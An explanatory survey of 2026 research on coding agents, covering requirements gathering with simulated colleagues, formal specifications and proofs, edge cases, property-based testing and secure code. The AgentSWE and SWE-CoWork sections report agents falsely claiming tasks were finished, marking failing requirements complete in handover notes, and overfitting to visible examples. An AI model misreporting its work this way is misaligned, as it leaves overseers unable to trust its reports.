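A freelancer on Upwork mostly deals with one client, but in a larger company different people know different parts of what the software should do, and some of their information is out of date. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 101 assignments, each in a different real repository. The agent joins an engineering organisation with 26 simulated colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only some of the facts. It has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions, and make a change that passes hidden tests.

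KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German trade article, describes the scale of the tasks. The agent gets a handoff note of about 200 words and eight hours to work. The requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, a project board, chats and documents. A typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, more than twenty times the size of the average change in SWE-bench Pro.

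Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for the new behaviour but completed only seven of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed eight. None of the other nine models completed more than one. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, which is a strict standard for work of this size. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting each of twelve independent requirements would complete the assignment only 7% of the time.

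Lei and colleagues also gave Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both, but neither completed more assignments. In SWE-Clar, the same help raised the number of completed tasks by more than half. The difference may come from size, since an agent can get much more wrong in 3,000 lines, even when it knows everything it should build. The two experiments also used different models.

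The researchers then traced what Opus 5.5 did with individual requirements. On average, 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason, according to KIberblick, is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never asked again. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent, on average, no messages and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

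Opus often failed tests even when it already had the relevant requirement. This was true of 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. The agent also had to write a handover note, and 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as complete failed their tests. An incorrect report can do more damage than an unfinished feature, because a manager who reads that the permission rule is in place has no reason to check it.

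Forgetting to ask again seems easy to fix, since a program around the model could keep a list of open questions and send reminders, as many human engineers' calendars do. But the experiment with complete requirements suggests that reminders alone would produce more working features but few, if any, additional finished assignments.

Agents seem to do better when they can look up the answer. *SlackBench* (2026) has 140 tasks set in reconstructed project histories, with chats, documents and code. The best systems score around 80%, but most score below 66%, and one recurring weakness is failing to notice that a request rests on a false premise. The tasks differ too much from SWE-CoWork's for a direct comparison, but an agent that searches old messages does not depend on a busy colleague to reply.

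### When the request is clear and the agent still misses it

An agent given a complete written requirement has nothing left to ask about, but it can still deliver something other than what was required. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other agents, each for a particular job such as translating scientific PDFs. The coding agent starts from nothing in ten tasks, adds features to an existing product in another ten, and tries to raise a working agent's score in the other five.

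For the first two groups, the agent gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can test its work on the examples while working, within a limit. The researchers then run the finished product on six hidden cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Suppose the invoice company's specification said the export must handle every currency, but both sample invoices were in euros. An export that worked only for euros would pass both examples but wouldn't work for a customer in Japan who invoices in yen.

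Agents built from scratch that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The best averages were 19.1 for new agents and 31.6 for changes to existing ones. Wang and colleagues found products that fitted the visible examples too closely, code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran, and coding agents that claimed to have finished when their own records contradicted them. Scores stayed low even when the researchers gave the coding agents more examples and told them to test their work.

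Neglect of the requirement only partly explains the fall from 90 to 9.9. A product also scores zero on a case if it fails to start, runs out of time or returns unreadable output. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the tasks, and the researchers added capabilities to make the first group harder. Even so, a customer who saw two successful demonstrations would badly misjudge the product, and if she does not read code, they may be her only evidence.

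### Do simulated clients behave like real ones?

The client in SWE-Clar is easier to deal with than most real ones. It is always available, knows everything it wants, and has a supervisor to correct it. Without the supervisor, the client would have misled the agents fairly often. The supervisor sent back 561 draft replies across 4,418 questions, and about 300 of those drafts were wrong. After revision, fewer than 60 of the 561 were wrong.

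In another way it is harder. A real client may mention the sales assistants while talking about something else, but this one has instructions not to volunteer unrelated requirements. It never changes its mind, though, so the agent never has to undo work for that reason. Where a real client had changed their mind, the researchers kept only the final version.

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) tries to make simulated users harder to work with. One corrects small details, one stays vague, and one reverses the goal partway through. These roles are based on a study of real sessions with coding agents, in which users pushed back against what the agent had done in 41% of turns. In one trial, an agent that received the full description of a bug fixed it with a single line. With the vague user, the same agent rewrote much more code, which fixed the bug but broke ten tests that had passed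 before. The pilot shows that a user's manner can affect the result. However, it covered only 11 tasks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by now, so it is little guide to how large the effect is for current agents.

None of this shows that an agent's score with simulated people predicts its results with real ones. The colleagues in SWE-CoWork are also played by a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and KIberblick notes that the study does not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. A direct test would have the same agents question real clients about the same projects.

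SWE-Clar does not show how agents compare with human analysts. It scores nine models but no freelancers, and its method would make a freelancer's score misleading. The list of requirements comes from conversations that real freelancers had with their clients. If a freelancer never discovered that the client's accountant needed a certain date format, that requirement is not on the list. The original freelancers would score close to 100% by definition, and an agent that asked a question they had missed would get no credit for it. The freelancers could also keep talking to the client throughout the job. A fair test would give human analysts and agents the same new clients and the same amount of time, then have the clients judge the software after using it for a while.

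### Is intent private to people?

Some people doubt that better models could ever close the gap. They argue that a specification is right only if it matches what the customer wants, and only she knows what that is, so an AI cannot be better than people at writing one.

Human engineers cannot read a customer's mind either. They have to infer what she wants from her words, her business and what similar customers have wanted before. If an AI could not write a good specification because the customer's intent is private, a human engineer could not write one either.

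The objection is stronger if it concerns shared experience. An engineer has worked in an office and can imagine why a firm would not want a sales assistant to see everybody's invoices. He may also have overheard the argument that led to the rule. Some of this advantage comes from access to information, and a company can narrow the gap by letting the agent read its records. Models can also infer a good deal already. In SWE-Clar, Astra answered 404 of the 512 questions correctly, although the client had fully disclosed only 249 of the initially missing requirements. At least 155 of its correct answers therefore came from the project files, incomplete replies or inference.

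The customer's knowledge is also limited. She asked for a spreadsheet because she had not thought of sending the figures directly. An observer who watched her retype invoices every quarter might understand what she needs better than she could explain it.

An AI could build three versions of the export in an afternoon and let the customer try them, which is easier for her than judging a written description. Astra's questions and code cost an average of $5.39 per task in SWE-Clar, so discarding two versions would waste little money. The AI could also interview all four hundred customers who might use the export, while a product team would have time for perhaps ten.

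Current agents make little use of these advantages. They stop asking questions while much is still unknown, and they fail to follow up with people who were busy. Answering questions also takes people's time, and four hundred customers may not want to be interviewed about a detail such as date formats. The benchmarks can't measure whether prototypes would help, because their simulated clients have a fixed list of requirements that doesn't change when they see one.

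Real clients learn from seeing the product. The customer may open her file, find forty columns and realise that she only wanted a total for each client. If she had not yet formed that preference, no question could have revealed it earlier. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar where requirements came up after the initial request, an average of 31% of those requirements appeared after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients had probably changed their minds or seen a draft, though others may have forgotten to mention something. Human engineers face the same difficulty, and whoever can show a working version sooner will learn what the client wants sooner.

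Conflicts between people are different because more information may not resolve them. Suppose the firm's sales director wants assistants to export every invoice and its data protection officer objects. An agent can find the rules that apply, set out the options and estimate what each would cost. Somebody with authority over both people still has to choose and answer for the choice. A human engineer would also be wrong to settle this quietly in code. The firm could authorise an AI to decide such questions, but becoming better at asking them would not give an AI that authority.

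## Writing specifications that a machine can check

An engineer who knows what a customer wants can write some of it as a formal specification, in a logical language instead of English. If somebody also supplies a proof that the code meets the specification, a computer can check the proof. Such a proof can show that the spreadsheet export works for every list of invoices a firm could have, not just the ones tested. During 2026, AI systems became very good at writing these proofs for small programs. How useful the proofs are depends on the specifications.

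### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The formal specification of a function usually has two parts, a precondition that the input must meet and a postcondition that the output must then meet. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the item at position *k* from a list, counting from zero. The precondition is that *k* is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one item shorter, the items before position *k* stay where they were, and the items after it move one place to the left. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and *k* = 2, only 1, 2, 4, 5 meets all three.

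Write *P*(*x*) for the precondition and *Q*(*x*, *y*) for the postcondition. A program *f* meets the specification if

for every input *x*: if *P*(*x*) is true, then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true.

The specification puts no limit on what happens when *P*(*x*) is false. If somebody calls the function with *k* = 5 on a list of five items, the function may return anything.

Loops make such statements hard to prove, because a loop can run any number of times. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Take a program that reverses the digits of a number by moving the last digit across, one pass at a time:

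| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| none | 321 |

The invariant is that, in every row, reversing the remaining digits and attaching them to the result so far gives the right answer. In the last row no digits remain, so the result must be right. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found essentially this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes. The proof is about 150 lines long, but nobody has to read it because a computer checks it.

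### Too strong or too weak

A formal specification can fail by rejecting a correct program, accepting a wrong one, or both. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example for a function that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list has more than one item, and the postcondition is that the result is at least zero. This specification accepts the wrong answer 5 for the list 3, 7 and rejects the correct answer −1 for the list −3, −1. It also accepts any result for a list with one item, because the precondition excludes such lists.

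A specification can easily be too weak. Suppose the invoice company wants a function that sorts invoices by amount, and an engineer requires only that the amounts in the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The engineer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same invoices as the input, each the same number of times.

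For a list of numbers, the specification is now complete, because each list has only one ascending rearrangement. But if Ann and Cy both have invoices for €20, either invoice can come first. The invoices may have been in date order before, and the customer may expect those with equal amounts to stay that way. Programmers call a sort stable if it keeps equal items in their original order. If the customer needs a stable sort, the specification needs a third clause. A proof won't reveal that the clause is missing, because stable and unstable sorts both meet the specification without it.

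A specification that is too strong is easier to notice than one that is too weak, because people will eventually investigate why they can't prove that a correct program meets it. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to the mistake.

### Using broken programs to test a specification

One way to find weak specifications is to break a correct program on purpose and see whether the specification rejects the broken version, which researchers call a mutant. The table shows four mutants of the sorting function for the input Ann €20, Bo €10, Cy €20.

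| Mutant | Ascending order | Ascending, and a rearrangement | Ascending, a rearrangement, and stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Returns the input unchanged | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Drops Cy, because €20 has already appeared | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Puts Cy before Ann | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| **Mutants caught** | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

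Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, applied this idea to 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, with more than 20 mutants for a typical function. Some mutants were mechanical changes, such as an altered condition, and others were written by a language model. A model then wrote postconditions for the original function. Zhang and Zhai counted the postconditions as correct if they held while the project's own tests ran, and as complete if they also caught every mutant.

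On a single attempt, GPT-5's postconditions were correct for 48% of the functions and complete for 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct for 63% but complete for only 21%. A model can raise its correctness score by writing postconditions that require very little. In a sample of 50 mutants that correct postconditions had missed, the cause in 78% of cases was that the postconditions did not constrain the returned value enough. Some checked only its type or a rough range, much like requiring only that the largest number in a list be at least zero.

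Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Unfamiliar notation was also part of the problem. A short guide to the specification language raised Sonnet 4.5's correctness to 81%, but its completeness to only 28%.

Mutant scores are imprecise. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a benchmark that has 33 mutants of a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. An exact specification caught only 94% of them, because two behave exactly like the original. An empty specification, which accepts everything, still scored 9%, because the verifier (the program that checks code against a specification) failed to prove a range check in the altered code. Catching a mutant also shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out. People can inspect the mutants that get through,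 but this takes a lot of work and produces many false alarms, according to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026).

### Specification, code and proof

People who claim that AI can write "verified software" often mix up three tasks: writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code meets it. The benchmark VERINA, from which the list example comes, tests them separately. Its 189 tasks use Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. VeriContest, published in May 2026, also tests them separately, using 946 programming-contest problems in the language Rust. The table gives the best general-purpose model's results on each benchmark when that benchmark was new, with one attempt per task.

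| Benchmark | Model | Specification | Code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (2025) | OpenAI o3 | 52.3% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| VeriContest (2026) | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 92.2% | 14.0% |

Proof was by far the weakest of the three. GPT-5.5 completed all three tasks for only 5.3% of the VeriContest problems.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on vericoding, which means writing both code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust) leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of the steps. The tasks also differed between languages, so the differences in success rate can't be attributed to the language alone.

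Proof scores have risen quickly since then. *P³* (2026) describes a method in which an agent plans the program and the proof together. Given VERINA's specifications, Claude Opus 4.7 used this method to produce code and proofs that Lean accepted for 74.6% of the tasks. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for all 1,007 VeriContest problems, including the extra ones. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

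That result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 14%, because Opus 5.5 had up to three hours per theorem, could run Lean any number of times, and worked with a translation of each Rust program into Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also work for Asymptotic, which built the translation system. But the change of method can't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 also tried the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under VeriContest's original rules, and failed on only one. Small models have improved too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

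Larger programs are still difficult. In August, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The strongest agent mostly got stuck when it failed to find a few invariants that many proofs depended on. These models are a generation older than Opus 5.5, so the scores may already be out of date.

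In all these newer results, the specifications came from people or earlier benchmarks. The results show that an AI could probably prove that the invoice company's sorting function meets the three clauses, once somebody has thought of all three.

### How well do models write specifications?

Published scores for writing specifications differ widely, largely because it is hard to decide whether a specification is right. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve this problem by requiring proofs. For each of 161 small programming problems, the model had to write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It also had to write a program and prove that it met the hidden specification. In the original test, no system completed all these steps for more than one of the 161 problems.

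In May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that the hidden specifications were a large part of the problem. They ran three current coding agents on the benchmark and concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them. For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so an agent could write a good specification that didn't match the hidden one.

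In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that were valid readings of the description for 157 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 56 equivalent to the hidden specifications. GPT-5.4 wrote 140 valid specifications and also proved 56 equivalent. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, so the counts of 157 and 140 call for some caution, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable.

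Claude's 157 out of 161 is much higher than the 48% that GPT-5.5 scored on VeriContest. The VeriContest problems are harder, GPT-5.5 had only one attempt, and the benchmark graded the model's specifications mainly by running them on correct and incorrect examples. An agent judging its own specification may miss a case that these examples would expose.

A stricter test can also underrate the models. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 164 short functions. A specification passed if another model call proved that it accepted each correct example, and if no such proof could exist for an incorrect one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28%. When the researchers put their own expert-written specifications through the first part of this test, the best model completed the proofs for only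 30%. The 28% is therefore probably due more to the weakness of late-2025 models at proof than to bad specifications.

### What a proof does not guarantee

There is a strong but limited argument that proof would make AI reliably better than people. People overlook unusual inputs, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. If an AI can prove its code correct for about a dollar, it can rule out whole classes of bugs that even a careful engineer would sometimes let through. A reviewer would only have to read the specification, which has a median length of four lines in VERINA, compared with nine for the code.

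But the proof guarantees only that the code agrees with the specification. For the rule about what sales assistants may export, an engineer might require that every invoice in the file be one the user may see. An empty file meets this requirement, just as an empty list meets the first specification of sorting. The specification must also require the file to include every invoice the user may see. A program could meet both requirements for every user and still write dates that the accountant's software cannot read, or turn "=Design Studio" into an error message.

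Proving a program correct also doesn't always reveal faults in its specification. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against CLEVER's human-written specifications, it reported a fault in 44 of them. For another 34 problems where Sosso and colleagues found a fault, Claude still wrote a program and proved it correct. This happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker.

The danger is greater when the same model reads the code and writes the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs, 903 of which were wrong answers that people had submitted to programming contests. They had models such as GPT-5.5 write a specification from the contest problem and a program, without telling them whether the program was correct. A good specification should make verification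 fail for a wrong program.

Some of the wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. Having the model first work out the requirement on its own, and then refine the specification with feedback, did not fully solve the problem. A method that has a language model reason about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether the program met its requirement. If an agent at the invoice company mistakenly made the export leave out unpaid invoices, and then wrote its specification from that code, it could produce a valid proof that the export leaves them out.

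When an agent has to prove its code correct, the code can also get worse in ways the specification doesn't cover. In five of the Vero runs, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The new code behaved correctly but was less efficient. At a firm with two million invoices, an export that has been proved correct could still time out before the file is ready.

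A human engineer can use the same tools. She can write the export herself and have an AI prove it correct, or let the AI write both the code and the proof. If both she and a fully automated system can get proofs easily, whichever writes the better specification will have the advantage.

### Can people review formal specifications?

Reviewing a formal specification can show a customer or engineer that a request was ambiguous. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), a programmer wants a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. The description leaves open whether 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, and the programmer could pick the one for 1, 3, which requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input.

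The chosen postcondition resolves the ambiguity, but it is still too weak. An empty list satisfies it, because there are no numbers in the list to break the rule. A programmer focused on how to handle the second 2 could easily miss that.

Specialists miss such things too. The people who wrote CLEVER's specifications intended the benchmark to be free of trivial solutions, but about half of the specifications were still arguably wrong. Most of the faults came from how the writer expressed an idea in Lean. In 15 problems, for example, the writer used "and" where the specification needed "if … then". Suppose a specification should require that if a list has any items, the result is the largest one. With "and", the specification looks almost the same, but it also requires the list to have items, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

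Vero also reviewed every specification by hand, and let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it. These proofs revealed several errors that the manual review had missed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such a check can't establish that a specification captures what somebody meant. It would catch the faulty "and", but an empty list would still satisfy the rule about duplicates.

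A reviewer may do better with examples than with formulas. If an AI shows the programmer that her rule would accept an empty list as the output for the input 1, 2, 2, 3, she can see that something is wrong without knowing formal logic. The AI could search for such examples by generating mutants. It would have to generate ones that expose the flaw, and she would still have to recognise that their outputs are wrong.

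### A skill that few engineers use

Formal specifications are rare in ordinary software. Bursuc and colleagues write that engineers formally verify only a tiny fraction of all software, because verification takes much more work than programming. Yang and colleagues needed several weeks of expert labour to write and review specifications for their 164 short functions, even though they had years of experience in proving theorems.

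An AI can easily beat the average engineer at this task, since most engineers hardly ever do it. Comparing AI with specialists is more informative, and the CLEVER audit comes closest to that. In the audit, 80 of the human specifications were arguably faulty, while Claude found faults in only 10 of its own in a first run and two in a second, after it had received general advice on writing them. But Claude was judging its own work, and CLEVER confirmed only the faults in the human specifications. The human writers also had no agent checking theirs.

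Most software has no formal specification, only a paragraph of English and some tests. An AI that added even a modest one, such as the rule about who may see which invoices, could give the invoice company a guarantee that it would never have paid an engineer to produce.

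## Edge cases and rare failures

Even when an agent can prove its code correct, somebody still has to think of the unusual cases. Current agents find many bugs in existing programs but often leave similar ones in the code they write.

### Six kinds of edge case

Edge cases differ in what it takes to think of them. The spreadsheet export could run into at least six kinds.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
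| Boundary value | A new firm has no invoices yet, so the file has no rows |
| Malformed input | An invoice from an older system has 31 February as its date |
| Combination of valid features | Discounts work and so do foreign currencies, but the export subtracts a discount in dollars from a total in euros |
| Concurrency or partial failure | A colleague deletes an invoice while the export is running, or the server stops halfway and leaves a file that looks complete |
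| Hostile use | A client chooses a name that is a harmful spreadsheet formula |
| Domain knowledge | The Kuwaiti dinar has three decimal places, so rounding to two changes what a client owes |

A careful engineer habitually tests boundary values, such as an empty list, a list with one item and the longest list allowed. Combinations are harder to cover because there are so many. If the export had 20 on/off options, there would be 190 pairs of options and over a million possible combinations overall. The dinar's third decimal is obvious to anyone who has invoiced a client in Kuwait, but another engineer could read the whole repository without learning about it. It is probably in a language model's training data, but the model still has to apply it when writing code that rounds amounts.

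Handling a listed case is therefore easier than thinking of an unlisted one, and it takes a different skill. If the specification mentions dinars, the agent only has to change how the export rounds. The Django task tested only the handling of listed cases.

### Why a high average can hide rare failures

Suppose the export has to cope with 40 unusual conditions, and an agent handles each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it handles all of them is

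0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

With a probability of 0.999 for each condition, the chance of handling all of them rises to 0.96. The agent with a probability of 0.98 would miss at least one condition in more than half of its exports, and the agent with 0.999 would do so in about one in 25. A benchmark that reported the average share of conditions handled would still give them similar scores, 98% and 99.9%.

The gaps may also take a while to show up in use. A condition that occurs in one out of 10,000 exports hardly affects the average result, but if a company's customers run 100,000 exports a month, it will occur about ten times a month.

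The calculation changes if failures are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. Suppose the agent is careful on 90% of exports, handling each condition with probability 0.999, and careless on the rest, where the probability drops to 0.809. The average is still 0.98, but about 86% of its exports now handle all 40 conditions. The careless exports each miss seven or eight conditions on average, so a reviewer who tried ten of the 40 conditions would catch almost 90% of them.

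Correlated mistakes do harm when a team relies on several checks. If three reviewers each miss one gap in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one gap in a thousand. If they share the same blind spots, as three copies of one model may well do, the second and third reviewers catch nothing new and one gap in ten gets through.

### One success or every success

Running an agent several times on the same task shows whether its failures repeat. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent runs, then

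chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance of success on every run = *p*ᵏ

Researchers often call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. For *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, pass@k is above 0.999 and pass^k is about 0.33. Pass@k is useful if somebody can recognise a good result and discard the others. A company that merges whatever the agent produces should care more about pass^k, which is why it mattered that Opus 5.5 so rarely repeated its successes on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

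Real runs are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. According to Scale Labs, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.5% of its runs across the three parts of *SWE Atlas* in May 2026. If the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded three times out of three on about 8% of the tasks, but it did so on 29.2%.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 63 runs across 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task was run three times, the one task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures.

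Security failures can be even more persistent. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports five sessions of Claude Code, with the model Sonnet 5.5, on each of 48 tasks. A single session produced working and secure code 86.7% of the time. At least one of the five sessions did so on 87.5% of the tasks, so the four extra attempts barely improved the success rate. The agent failed in all five sessions on the other six tasks. If failures had been independent and occurred at the same rate, even one such task would have been very unlikely.

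### Writing tests for existing code

The people who build a benchmark also have to think of edge cases. HumanEval, an early benchmark of short Python problems, had only a handful of tests for each problem. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added far more, and scores fell because some programs that had passed the old tests failed on inputs those tests didn't cover. The extended version, HumanEval+, has since lost much of its value too. Kadam describes it as likely contaminated and says the strongest models score close to the maximum.

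The Test Writing part of SWE Atlas measures whether agents can write good tests, using 90 tasks from 11 repositories. The agent gets a working program that lacks tests for some of its behaviour, along with a short description of what to test. The agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail after the graders remove the code under test. A language model then checks the tests against criteria written by experts, and the agent fails the task if its tests miss any mandatory criterion.

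GPT-5.4 had the highest score in May, at 44.4%. By October, Scale Labs listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 62.2%. In between, Scale Labs changed the data to stop agents from looking up solutions. That should have made the tasks harder, so the improvement is probably real.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that applies rules to incoming mail, such as marking messages as read or deleting them. It chose a case in which all the messages had already been read, so the function had nothing to do, and checked that it returned zero and left the mailbox unchanged. The graders then replaced the whole function with a line that always returns zero, and the test still passed. The reference solution used unread messages, so its test failed when the function stopped working.

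In many of the failures Scale Labs examined in May, agents tested what a function should do but rarely tested what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. At the invoice company, such an agent would check that a sales assistant can export her own invoices but might never check that she cannot export anyone else's.

However, the scores do not separate the two skills. In one Scale Labs example, the request lists five scenarios for the agent to test, including an export after somebody has deleted a document. An agent could do well on that task by testing the scenarios it was given.

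### Finding bugs in mature software

Property-based testing can find cases that nobody listed. The tester states a property that should be true for every valid input and writes a generator that produces inputs. The test then checks the property on hundreds of them. For the export, one property might be that a spreadsheet program shows the same client names as the invoice application. If the generator put random symbols into names, it would eventually produce one that began with an equals sign, even if the tester had never heard of spreadsheet formulas. Unlike a proof, the test covers only the inputs that the generator produced.

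Finding good properties takes time and knowledge, which has kept property-based testing less popular than ordinary tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, write properties and run the tests. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid, but only 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The reviewers' initial judgements agreed only weakly, which suggests that it is hard to tell a bug from intended behaviour in somebody else's code.

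One valid report concerned NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. Rounding errors sometimes caused a function to return negative random numbers, which it should never do, and the maintainers merged a fix. Assessing another report required domain knowledge. The agent expected Easter to fall on a Sunday, but found a function that returned other weekdays when set to use the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the results were intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ, but agreed that this was confusing.

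A year later, Naziri, Qin and colleagues tried the same method with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs (*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, 2026). These included the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. They reported 180 bugs. By the time the paper was published, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet decided on 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

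One of the failures in PostgreSQL involved a combination of valid features. A function that picks the *n*th value from a range of rows gave an empty result when the range began after the current row and also left out rows tied with it. In the database ArangoDB, the agent found a boundary case where replacing text inside an empty string returned no value instead of an empty string. Only 24 of the 180 bugs made a program crash, hang or stop with an error. The others produced wrong results, so a test could find them only if it could check whether the result was correct.

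The share of valid findings depends mostly on how much filtering came first. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a working demonstration for each suspected bug. They started with more than two thousand unreliable reports and ended with 121 new bugs, 108 of which developers confirmed.

| What people checked | Number | Valid or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test failures, random sample (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 30% |
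| The agent's own bug reports, sample after removing the lowest-ranked fifth (Maaz and colleagues) | 50 | 56% |
| The agent's highest-ranked bug reports (Maaz and colleagues) | 21 | 86% |
| New bugs with a working demonstration (Zhao and colleagues) | 121 | 89% |
| Reports that maintainers had decided on (Naziri and colleagues) | 112 | 97% |

The last figure is high partly because an AI agent discarded likely false alarms and the researchers read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. Without such filtering, maintainers have to separate the real bugs from the false alarms themselves. Luu mentions an engineer who spent a day sorting through reports from Anthropic's Mythos model, some of which described real vulnerabilities and some of which were worthless.

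*Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports the largest count, 349 bugs in 14 systems, found using generators that coding agents built and tuned. Of these, 63 were in the database SQLite and 16 in PostgreSQL. Both have been in heavy use for decades, but the bugs may be newer, since both programs keep changing. In one experiment, agents worked on five systems for about eight hours with little human steering and found 80 bugs, for $330 in model fees. Sixty-one of those bugs were in three recent rewrites of older programs, and bugs were harder to find in the other two systems.

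Even so, people had used and tested most of these programs for years without removing the bugs, and an agent can now find some of them for a few dollars each, though it misses many. Naziri and colleagues ran the agent's tests for 12 hours alongside MetaMut, a specialised tool for testing compilers. MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. MetaMut had an advantage because it was built to find crashes and tested the whole of each compiler, while the agent's tests covered 30 features of each.

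Luu has a similar impression from working with fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it many generated inputs. A fuzzer written by a language model usually finds real bugs within minutes, but it misses basic things that one hastily written by a person would cover. He finds models poor at deciding how to vary inputs and which variations to combine. His standard is unusually high. He used to work at the chip designer Centaur, which ran tests constantly on about 1,000 machines and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

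### When nobody mentions security

Security is a good test of whether agents think of cases the specification leaves out, because customers rarely ask for software that resists attack. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. For each vulnerability, they removed the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the program, and had an agent rewrite it. They described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether an attack succeeded.

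Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked and was secure for only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others did so for between 16.4% and 24.7%.

One task was to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded archives. The agent with Kimi K3 wrote its own tests and used them to find and fix a problem with corrupt archives. But it read the files with a function that also executes instructions hidden in them, so an attacker could make the server create any objects they chose. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer version of the same function and passed.

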